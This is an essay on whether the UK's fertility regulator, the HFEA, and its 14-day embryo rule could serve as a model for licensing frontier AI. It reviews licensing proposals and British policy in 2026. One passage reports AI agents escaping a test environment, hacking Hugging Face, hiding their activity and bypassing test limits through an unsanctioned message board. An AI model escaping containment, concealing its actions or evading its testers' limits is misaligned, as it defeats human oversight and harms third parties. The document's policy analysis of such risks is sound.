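# The HFEA as a model for licensing frontier AI research

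## What the HFEA is and how its licensing works

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility treatment and research on human embryos in the United Kingdom. Parliament created it through the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (the 1990 Act), whose licensing rules took effect on 1 August 1991. The Act bans some activities outright and allows others only under an HFEA licence. According to the HFEA's reform proposals, *Modernising fertility law* (2023), it was the first law of its kind in the world. Parliament has overhauled the Act once, in 2008, and the last of the new rules took effect in 2010.

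A government that licensed the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would have to decide what to forbid regardless of the benefits and whom to trust with the remaining decisions. Parliament answered these questions for embryos in 1990, which makes the HFEA worth studying as a model.

Embryo research is the laboratory study of human embryos in the first days after fertilisation. It is closely tied to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and then place the embryo in the womb. The first IVF baby was born in 1978. Patients donate some research embryos, and scientists create others for particular projects. The research is relevant to infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. The moral dispute is over the loss of the embryos, since an embryo given to research can never afterwards be placed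 in a woman.

The 1990 Act takes a middle position between treating an embryo as a person, which would lead to a ban on research, and treating it as ordinary tissue, which would require little more than the donors' consent. It follows the Warnock Committee, the government inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. The HFEA still defends this position, arguing that an embryo's potential "does make it different from all other human tissue", however common IVF may now be. In practice, a scientist needs a good reason and permission to work on an embryo, and past a certain point the work is prohibited whatever the reason.

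### What the Act forbids, what it licenses and what it leaves alone

The HFEA cannot license some acts. Under the 14-day rule, nobody may keep or use a human embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears, which the law assumes happens within 14 days at the latest. The primitive streak is the faint line of cells that first marks out the body's axis. Nobody may put a human embryo into an animal, or place in a woman any embryo that is not "permitted". A permitted embryo must have been created with an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, and nobody may have altered its DNA or added cells from elsewhere. This definition rules out cloned and gene-edited babies. Clinics may not help parents choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious condition that affects only or mainly one sex.

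The Act introduces the 14-day rule with the words "a licence cannot authorise", which bind the regulator as well as the laboratory. The HFEA therefore has no power to approve research on an embryo past that limit, however strong the project.

The ban on altered DNA has one exception. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause serious illness in children. The Act lets ministers, but not the HFEA, make regulations that allow treated eggs or embryos solely to prevent such disease. Ministers made these regulations in 2015, and the HFEA approved three applications in 2025-26.

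Other activities are prohibited unless a licence permits a particular holder to carry them out. These include creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body, storing eggs or sperm, and treating a patient with donated eggs or sperm. A laboratory must therefore have a licence before it starts. The HFEA can grant only the four kinds of licence listed in the Act: treatment, storage, research, and "non-medical fertility services", which covers businesses that obtain and distribute sperm. If an activity needs a licence but fits none of these, it stays unlawful until the law changes.

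Other activities need no licence. The Act governs embryos outside the human body, so it does not cover natural conception or pregnancy. A doctor needs no permission from the HFEA to inseminate a woman with her partner's sperm if it has been neither processed nor stored. Work on material outside the legal definitions of embryo, egg and sperm also needs no licence. Ministers can widen those definitions by regulation, because science can produce things the drafters did not foresee.

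This unlicensed activity can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In 2023 the HFEA complained that companies were offering more and more elements of fertility care online or otherwise beyond its reach. The Act covers only particular activities involving embryos, eggs and sperm, so a business that does none of them falls outside it, even if its customers may think of it as a fertility clinic.

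### One licence, taken apart

Suppose a university team wants to find out why many embryos stop growing in their first week. The Act lists the purposes that can justify embryo research, including treating infertility, understanding miscarriage and learning how embryos develop. This project therefore has a lawful aim, but the HFEA can license it only if it is satisfied that the team could not get its answer without using embryos.

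Under Schedule 2 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, a research licence can cover only one project, in one place, under one supervisor. A fertility clinic that also does research must hold separate treatment and research licences. The HFEA must find the premises suitable before it grants a licence, and the team may do the licensed work only there.

Each licence has a licence holder and a Person Responsible, who can be the same person. The licence holder may be a health trust, a company or an individual. The Person Responsible must be a named individual, who supervises the work and is legally responsible for it. For a treatment licence, the Act requires this person to have at least two years of relevant practical experience and either a university-level qualification in medicine or biology or a nursing qualification that the HFEA accepts. For most research licences, the Act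 leaves the HFEA to judge whether the person's training and experience are enough. In every case, the HFEA must be satisfied that the person's character is suitable.

The Person Responsible must ensure that staff are fit for the work, that equipment and practices are proper, that the laboratory keeps and disposes of embryos correctly, and that everyone follows the licence conditions. They must also ensure that the HFEA receives a report on the cause and outcome of any serious adverse event, which includes embryo mix-ups as well as risks to health.

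The HFEA thinks this part of the Act is out of date. One person may now be responsible for several clinics in a commercial group, but the Person Responsible may not delegate the role, and the law makes no provision for a deputy. The Act also gives the Person Responsible many duties but no formal power to make their employer change anything. This lack of power would be a problem for any licensing scheme that relies on a named individual, including one for AI, because that person can protect the public only if the company has to listen to them.

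Every licence carries conditions. The Act supplies a standard set, and the HFEA can add others for a particular holder. Among the standard ones:

- inspectors may enter the premises at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and watch the work;
- the holder must keep records in the form that the HFEA lays down, and send it information on request;
- nobody may pay or be paid for eggs, sperm or embryos unless the HFEA's directions allow it;
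- the people whose eggs, sperm or cells went into an embryo must have consented in writing to its use.

Donors must be offered counselling before they consent, and they can change their minds until the embryo has been used in the research. The HFEA cannot grant the licence until both the applicant and the Person Responsible have seen its conditions and acknowledged them in writing.

The Act limits treatment and storage licences to five years and research licences to three, and the government's summary, *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*, gives the same figures. The HFEA's guide for the public, *How we regulate*, instead gives a maximum of four years, with two years for a new clinic. Four years is the HFEA's usual practice for clinics, which it adopted to fit its inspections every two years and to spare clinics extra visits. It cannot apply to research licences because of the three-year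 limit.

The 1990 Act requires the HFEA to inspect licensed premises at least every two years, and the HFEA also inspects before it grants or renews a licence. Some inspections are unannounced. Inspectors can seize material that the HFEA may need for a licensing decision, and anyone who intentionally obstructs them commits an offence. The inspectors report to the HFEA's Licence Committee, which decides whether the licence should continue and on what terms. The HFEA then publishes their report on its website.

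The HFEA has proposed that it should decide how often to inspect, so that it could spend less time on clinics with a clean record and more on those that raise concerns. It has also proposed that licences could run indefinitely, which would remove the "cliff edge" of renewal. Many other health providers already hold licences of this kind. The case for indefinite licences is reasonable for a clinic that has done the same work well for twenty years. It is weaker for research, because a team whose licence expires has to show again that it still needs embryos, and a laboratory inspection is a poor way to check that.

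### The body that grants the licence

The HFEA is a small organisation. According to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026), it had 88 staff at the end of March 2026, equal to 85 full-time posts, and a board of 14 members. It shares an office floor in east London with five other public bodies. It is an arm's-length body, which means that it works closely with a government department but has some operational independence. The Department of Health and Social Care sponsors it, and the health secretary appoints every board member for up to three years at a time. But the HFEA is legally separate from the Crown, and the Act gives it, not the minister, the power to grant or refuse a licence.

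Besides licensing, the HFEA publishes a Code of Practice, which gives guidance on how to do licensed work properly and can be revised without a new Act. It keeps a register of donors, treatments and the children born from them, investigates serious incidents, and advises the health secretary on request. In 2025-26 it dealt with 961 incidents and 98 patient complaints about clinics, approved 84 more conditions for which clinics may test embryos, and handled 1,698 requests for access to its register.

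Nearly all the activity that the HFEA reports concerns clinics and their patients rather than embryo research, which is the closer parallel to AI development. The number of IVF patients rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, and most clinics are now private. Much of the HFEA's reputation therefore comes from supervising an established medical service with paying customers, which is different from deciding whether a new experiment should go ahead.

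The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023), led by Roland Green, considered whether to merge the HFEA with other health regulators that also inspect and issue licences. Green advised against a merger because the savings would be small, the regulators' fields overlap too little, and the public might lose confidence in the oversight of embryos.

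This modestly supports having a specialist regulator for AI too. The review rested on interviews, observed meetings, a round table and a visit to one clinic, so it records informed opinion and does not measure what a merged body would have done. It also found a drawback to being small. The department's sponsoring team relies heavily on the knowledge of a few officials and of the HFEA itself, so a minister might struggle to get a second opinion on the regulator's judgement from within the department.

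### Three things that "the HFEA model" can mean

Someone who recommends the HFEA as a model for AI may mean any of three things. They are easy to mistake for a single invention because all three came out of the same British effort to settle the law on embryos.

The HFEA model has three parts. The first is an inquiry that settles principles before anyone drafts a law. The Warnock Committee reported in 1984, six years before the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, and the HFEA still describes its reform proposals as an update of the Warnock settlement. The second is a fixed limit in statute that no licence can override, of which the 14-day rule is the best-known example. The third is a specialist licensing body with inspectors, a Code of Practice and the power to approve or refuse individual applicants.

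A country can have an inquiry, a fixed legal limit or a licensing body without the others. Parliament could write a fixed limit into the criminal law and leave enforcement to the police and the courts, with no regulator. It could also set up a licensing body with wide discretion and no fixed limit. Inquiries often lead to no law.

Each part of the model also depends on a different feature of embryo research. The Warnock inquiry dealt with a largely moral dispute, in which a philosopher had as much standing as a biologist. The 14-day rule works because anyone can count the days of an embryo's development. The licence works because the embryos are kept in a laboratory with a known address and a named supervisor, where an inspector can visit. Frontier AI might have a good substitute for one of these features and none for another. Each part therefore needs to be tested separately, because one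 part's success with embryos is weak evidence that another would work for AI.

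## What a licence for frontier AI would cover

A licence in the strict sense makes an activity unlawful unless an authority has permitted it beforehand. The authority permits a named holder to do stated work under conditions, and can withdraw that permission. A scientist who keeps a human embryo in a laboratory without an HFEA licence therefore breaks the law, even if the work is careful and harms nobody. An equivalent law for AI would bar companies from training, running or releasing certain models without a regulator's prior approval.

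Policy papers on AI often discuss licensing alongside milder rules that let a company start without approval. Under licensing, a company cannot start if the regulator does nothing.

| Rule | What the company must do before it starts | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Obtain permission | The work stays unlawful |
| Registration | Notify the regulator | The work goes ahead |
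| Disclosure duty | Report or publish certain facts, before or after starting | The work goes ahead, and outsiders know more about it |
| Duty to prevent harm | Take whatever precautions the law expects | The work goes ahead, and the company risks a penalty later |
| Liability | Nothing | The work goes ahead, and injured people can sue |

American drug law shows why the last column matters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sent out 633 crates of a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation, recounts this history and how Congress responded. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to refuse it. If the FDA missed the deadline, the company could sell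 the drug. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and gave the FDA power over trials of effectiveness as well as safety. An AI licence with a short deadline and an understaffed regulator would work much like registration.

A regulator can also have the power to halt an activity that never needed its permission. The company can then start without approval, and the regulator has to learn of the danger, gather evidence and act in time. Under a licence, the company can't start until it has persuaded the regulator. Much of the British argument over AI in 2026 is about whether a power to halt would be enough.

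### Which part of AI development to license

HFEA licences cover projects, premises, a Person Responsible and the treatment of patients. Each has a rough counterpart in AI: the training run (the large computation that produces a model), the data centre, a named executive, and the release of the model. Legislators would have to choose where to require a licence, and every choice would leave some activities unlicensed.

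Data centres are the easiest to find. They are large buildings with heavy power supplies, and their operators know who rents a great deal of computing. A licence for the building would cover the computing behind a training run, whoever the developer was. But while an inspector in an embryo laboratory can look in the incubator, an inspector in a data centre can't tell by looking at the chips whether they are forecasting the weather or training a model. The regulator would have to rely on the operator's records of its customers and their work. It would also miss a run that a developer had split between several smaller sites. A British regulator could build on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under national cyber security rules, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Those rules are about attacks on the building,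 though, and have little to do with what its customers compute.

Licensing the training run would put the decision at the earliest useful point, before there is a model to steal. Nobody knows at that stage exactly what the model will be able to do, so the law needs some observable sign of which runs matter. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested this as a first way of identifying the relevant models, but warned that developers can also reach the state of the art through better data and new algorithms. An efficient model could therefore stay below the threshold. The threshold could also miss later improvements to a finished model, because new techniques can make it more capable without another large run.

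A training run also lacks the narrow aim of an embryo project, which has to serve a purpose listed in the Act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that frontier AI can serve many purposes. A company could truthfully write "medical research" on its application, and the same model might also help a criminal to write malware. The test of purpose and necessity, on which embryo licensing relies heavily, would therefore exclude few training runs.

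The role of Person Responsible would be easier to adapt to AI. Naming an executive would give the law someone to hold to account for licensed activities, though it would not settle which activities need a licence. This matters because the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risks. The executive would also need the power that the Person Responsible lacks, which for AI would mean being able to pause a training run or withdraw a product without the chief executive's agreement.

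Release is the closest equivalent to treatment, because it is when the work reaches the public. A release licence fits how people usually think about dangerous products, and the regulator would have a finished model to test. But it would not cover anything a company does with a model in-house, and the events of 2026 have made this a serious omission.

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to conceal their activity, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that the agents had got round their test limits by communicating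 through an unsanctioned message board. A licence for release would not have covered any of this, because the harm happened during a test.

Internal use also matters for the pace of development. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a letter that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read the letter to MPs on 30 November 2026 (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company could keep its strongest model private for a year and use it to design a successor without needing a release licence.

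An AI statute could close the gap by borrowing the three verbs that the 1990 Act applies to embryos: creating, keeping and using. They would cover training a model, holding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and running it, whether or not a customer saw it. "Keeping" would let a regulator set conditions against theft, and "using" would cover an internal test. But both verbs would cover too many people once a model is public. Millions of people use AI services, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, keeps a copy. Parliament could exempt people who use a model through a licensed company's service. It would struggle to regulate the downloads sensibly, which is a reason to decide on publication before anyone releases the weights.

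### The main proposals

The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues is an early and cautious version of the idea. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not mean agreeing with every claim. They wanted three things from government: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. To secure compliance, a government could empower a supervisory authority to identify and punish breaches, or it could license the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The suggested standards included risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring after release.

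"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities. It still recommended that regulators assume the next generation could have them, because nobody could reliably predict when they would emerge. The 1990 Act follows a similar logic, since the need for a licence depends on what kind of material the scientist is handling, not on proof that the particular experiment is harmful. The paper also conceded that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to serve as a legal one. Later proposals mostly use a compute threshold instead.

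*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure, taken mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It applies to any model that a company plans to train with more computing than some large threshold, and it works in stages:

1. Before training, the company needs a Training Authorization, which records the details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will develop, and checks on agreed safety and security measures.
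2. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the company plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out the conditions of lawful use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

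The company therefore needs permission twice, and the scheme covers the period when a thief could copy the model or staff could use it without announcing it. The paper still lists unsanctioned use, including use inside the company, first among its five main difficulties. The others are writing a complete list of requirements, designing experiments that show the requirements are met, the use of a compute threshold, which is a crude filter, and the burden on American innovation.

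There is reason to doubt that aircraft certification is a good model for licensing frontier AI. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, across more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA certifies machines whose ways of failing engineers have studied for generations, so this record is weak evidence that the same procedure would work on a technology whose failures still surprise its makers. The timing is also a problem. The regulator settles the requirements while the company is already spending its money, and *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over a hundred million dollars. A refusal at the end would waste that investment, so the regulator would face heavy pressure to approve. The HFEA takes its main decision before the research begins, when a refused team loses little more than its preparation.

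For Britain, the most explicit licensing plan comes from the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into a statutory regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, for which the developer must submit plans to reduce the risks, including how it would shut the system down;
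- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which must track their hardware and verify who their customers are;
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase its abilities.

The plan would also prohibit some kinds of AI outright, even below the thresholds, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. The second prohibition would apply to current practice, given what AISI's letter reports about how companies build their models.

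A data centre at the plan's compute-licence threshold of 10^17 operations a second, running at full capacity, would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the 10^25 operations that trigger a training licence. Ten such sites working together would need less than four months. The compute licence would therefore cover facilities that could contribute to a large run long before any of them could complete one alone. It would also cover many other facilities. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a university or modest cloud company with about a hundred of them would fall within the scheme.

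The application licence would amount to registration if developers received automatic approval by declaring that their products add no significant capability. But if the regulator checked every declaration, it would have to deal with every business that builds a product on a large model. The HFEA has no equivalent, because it licenses clinics but not what others make from the clinics' work.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a flexible, principles-based UK regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Principles-based rules set the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. For example, a rule might require a developer to keep control of its models at all times, without prescribing any particular test. Such rules suit a field in which the best methods change every few months, but a company may not know until late whether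 it has done enough, and the regulator needs staff with enough expertise to challenge the company's engineers. The regulator could enforce its principles through a duty and penalties, without issuing licences, or make them conditions of a licence, much as the HFEA backs the broad terms of an Act with a detailed Code of Practice.

The British proposals also differ on AISI's role. ControlAI wants it to become the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that it not regulate, and instead be an independent technical body that develops tests and supports outside assessors. AISI has the expertise that a licensing body would need, but it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and a company might share less with a body that could refuse it permission. The HFEA never faced this choice in the same form, since it does not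 run a research programme that depends on clinics' voluntary cooperation.

### The case for a licence, and the objections

The usual argument for licensing frontier AI is that the harm may be severe and irreversible and may happen before release, so a government that waits for evidence of harm will act too late. Each step of this argument has drawn criticism, above all from two American works published in 2024. In a law review essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing together. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models.

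The evidence on severity has grown since 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues could describe only possible dangers, such as a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon or that evades human control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that by autumn 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was describing rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI's letter warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

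Guha and colleagues would reply that a severe harm does not by itself justify licensing. They argue that proposals for AI regulation often fail to match the harm they are meant to address, and that changes to laws unrelated to AI may sometimes work better. For example, repairing vulnerable software faster would help against every cyberattacker, including those who use unlicensed models. Carpenter and Ezell object more fundamentally that the FDA can approve a drug because trials measure fairly well-understood benefits and harms, whereas with frontier AI it is deeply uncertain even which harms to test for.

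This objection is strong against any licence that claims to certify a model as safe, but weaker against licensing in general. The HFEA checks the purpose, people and premises of embryo research. It does not measure the harm done, and could not, since the dispute is over whether destroying an embryo is a harm at all. An AI licence could likewise set conditions such as secure storage, isolated testing and an executive with real authority. A regulator can verify these while the science of testing is still immature, but the licence could not assure the public that the model is harmless.

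The Hugging Face incident has made it hard to deny that harm can come before release. The dispute is now over whether a regulator could do much about it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the product is hard to define and that many parties are involved over an AI system's life. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer keeps adjusting a model, connects it to new tools, and hands it to other firms that change it again. A licence for one version would soon be out of date, and the regulator could not keep up if every change needed its own. It therefore seems better to license the developer's activity under continuing conditions, as the HFEA does with a research project, than to approve a model once, like a drug.

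Guha and colleagues also doubt that governments have the technical expertise to implement such rules. Britain is better placed than most countries to meet this objection, because AISI already tests frontier models. The government also says that its latest Budget put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI has shown that it can test models, but deciding whether a company may proceed takes different skills, and nobody has yet asked AISI to turn down a multi-billion-pound business and defend the decision in court.

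Irreversibility is the best argument for requiring permission first. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor the state can recall the copies, so a power to halt is nearly useless. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Carpenter and Ezell remark that AI risks may spread from one party to others, which arguably strengthens the case, because the people harmed may never have chosen to use the model. However, Guha and colleagues also make the general point that the aims of regulation conflict. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model and let small firms compete with large ones, so a regulator that refuses publication for the sake of safety gives up some outside scrutiny and some competition.

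Even if all of this is true, advocates of licensing still need to show that nothing milder would do. The law could instead require developers to notify the regulator before a large training run, let it test their models, and stop when told. A well-informed regulator with these powers could prevent many of the same disasters, and the harmless majority of projects would not have to wait in a queue. Licensing also risks favouring large firms that can afford the paperwork. A licence has the advantage when events move faster than an investigation can, or when the company knows something that the regulator does not, because the company must get approval before it proceeds and the regulator does not have to step in to stop it.

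The case for licensing is therefore strong when a company publishes the weights of a highly capable model or runs the first tests of a model that can act on its own over long periods, since one mistake in either may be impossible to undo. It is much weaker for an ordinary release through the company's own service, which the company can switch off the same day.

### British law at the end of 2026

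No British law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model. According to Ritchie and colleagues, by 2022 the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy, in which existing regulators oversaw the uses of AI and nobody regulated the underlying technology. ChatGPT's release late that year raised doubts about this approach. In 2023 the government set up AISI and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but it made no rules for frontier development. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models through binding rules. Rough records that the Labour government had not introduced a bill by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used those powers by then.

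AISI depends on voluntary access, which has failed before. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that an earlier parliamentary inquiry found AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. After the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

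Proposals in Parliament differ in scope. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's main worries were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI, so its proposed body would have a much wider job than a licensing authority for a few frontier developers.

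The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed parliamentary proposals in its report of 18 November. Its inquiry had opened in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee found ten gaps in the British framework. The law does not define acceptable harm, give AISI a right of access to models, or require independent checks on companies' safety claims. Controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient, and developers need not produce safety evidence before release or report incidents afterwards. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards against irreversible release, the rules on liability and the protection of whistleblowers are too weak.

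The committee made recommendations on each gap and proposed five overlapping approaches: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. None of the five is called licensing, but a law that required safety evidence before release and let a public body stop the release would come close to a licence in practice. The remaining difference, shown in the table above, would be that a release would go ahead if the public body failed to act.

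Ministers seem to have moved towards legislation in the autumn and then away from it. In early October the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Days later the Chinese news site TMTPost relayed a report that ministers were planning to make frontier companies submit safety reports and accept monitoring. By 2 December the policy was to seek international agreement before any dedicated British law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Two days earlier Burnham had set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that works for the public good. Britain wants other countries to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" during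 its 2027 G20 presidency. For now the Prime Minister's Office is offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the reason for waiting in a BBC interview a few days later. He rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models on the grounds that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China and a British law could cut the country off from the newest technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His warning about losing access applies most strongly to a release licence, since a foreign company could respond by not launching in Britain. It applies less to conditions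 on work done inside the country, where the worry would be that developers move the work elsewhere.

The government's own bill also fits poorly with this position. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. The clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham's office said on 30 November that the government would pass the bill. The HFEA relies on inspection, but a government can have the power to inspect without requiring anyone to apply for permission.

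## A fixed legal limit: the 14-day rule and its possible AI counterparts

A licensing law lets a regulator decide what may go ahead, but Parliament can also forbid the regulator to license some acts. It did this with the 14-day rule, and ControlAI and the MPs who want to ban superintelligence are asking for a similar limit on AI. Whether such a limit would work for AI depends on why it worked for embryos.

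### What the rule forbids

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* sets the limit at "the appearance of the primitive streak". Under a separate subsection, the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of 14 days at the latest, starting with the day the process of creating the embryo began. Time the embryo spends in storage, normally in a freezer, does not count.

A laboratory that creates an embryo on 1 June must stop work on it by the end of 14 June. If it freezes the embryo at the end of 4 June and thaws it a year later, ten days remain. If the primitive streak appears on day 13, work must end that day. If nobody can find a streak on day 14, the law still treats it as present, so a scientist cannot gain time by arguing that an embryo is developing slowly.

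Exceeding the 14-day limit is a crime, even for licence holders, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Researchers usually comply by destroying the embryo, so the rule does not save it, as the lawyers Charlotte Elves and Sheelagh McGuinness point out in a background paper for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017). The Council is an independent British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine.

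Parliament has had to change the start of the 14-day period once. The original Act counted from the day the egg and sperm were mixed. Cloning creates an embryo without mixing them, so the amended Act counts from the day the process of creating the embryo began.

### Why Warnock wanted a number

In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), the sociologist Sarah Franklin traces the choice of the primitive streak to a meeting of the Warnock Committee on 9 November 1983. The committee justified the choice in its report by saying that the streak marks the start of individual development. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one definite individual. In a talk summarised in the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock report and the 14-day rule*, Warnock later added that an embryo cannot suffer before this stage because its spinal cord and nervous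 system have not begun to develop.

These facts could have supported several different limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins. A limit based only on pain could have been set a few days before day 22 or 23, when the central nervous system begins to form, to leave a safety margin. The committee accepted that no stage of development was more important than another, but still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

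Warnock preferred a limit in days because it would be hard to dispute. Scientists might disagree about whether an embryo had reached a given stage or could feel pain, and a prosecution would then depend on expert evidence. But "everyone can count up to 14", as Warnock put it, and everyone can keep and examine records. The remark appears in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, an article by the bioethics journalist Michael Cook.

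Critics called the 14-day limit arbitrary. Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* reproduces Warnock's 2017 reply that the committee had not picked the number at random, although it might have chosen a slightly different one. Her reply seems right. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour does not mark the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous, and 28 might do as well, but drivers need one figure and there are good reasons not to set it at 90.

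The philosopher John Harris thought that the committee had fudged the question of the embryo's moral status. In a sense it had, since it asked how people should treat embryos but declined to say when a person begins. This had a practical advantage. The lawyer Jonathan Montgomery, who chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics when it published its 2017 collection, notes that legislators can support the same limit for different, even incompatible, reasons. One MP could vote for 14 days because of twinning, another because of pain, and a third to end the argument.

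Montgomery also writes that, besides binding the HFEA, the limit leaves any change to Parliament, because ministers cannot alter it by regulation. It also kept the 1990 debate focused on very early embryos, since ministers could answer fears about experiments on more developed ones by pointing to the ban.

Putting these explanations together, the rule had four features that a drafter of any fixed limit would want:

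- People can count it. A scientist, an inspector and a juror who look at the same dates will reach the same answer.
- An inspector can check it afterwards. Laboratory records show when staff created, froze and disposed of an embryo, so nobody has to be in the room on day 14.
- It has a reason that people with different moral views could accept, or at least put up with.
- When Parliament passed it, it forbade nothing that scientists were able to do.

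The 14-day rule barely restricted researchers for its first 26 years, because until 2016 laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only seven to nine days. That year, two teams, one at the University of Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, kept them alive for about 13 days. The Cambridge team then destroyed its embryos to comply with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and the Rockefeller team did so under American guidelines.

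The 14-day rule is weaker evidence that scientists will respect a firm limit than people sometimes suggest, because for most of its history no scientist had the means to break it. The Warnock Committee never expected this to remain true for so long, and the rule was not really tested until 2016.

### Pressure on the rule since 2016

Calls to extend the limit came almost at once. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop in December 2016, and Montgomery concluded in a summary that there was no clear case for change. Researchers had not yet shown what they could learn only by going past day 14, and nobody had a replacement limit that would serve the same legal purpose. Warnock also opposed an extension so soon, and told the Progress Educational Trust's conference that scientists should first study the newly accessible week between day 7 and day 14.

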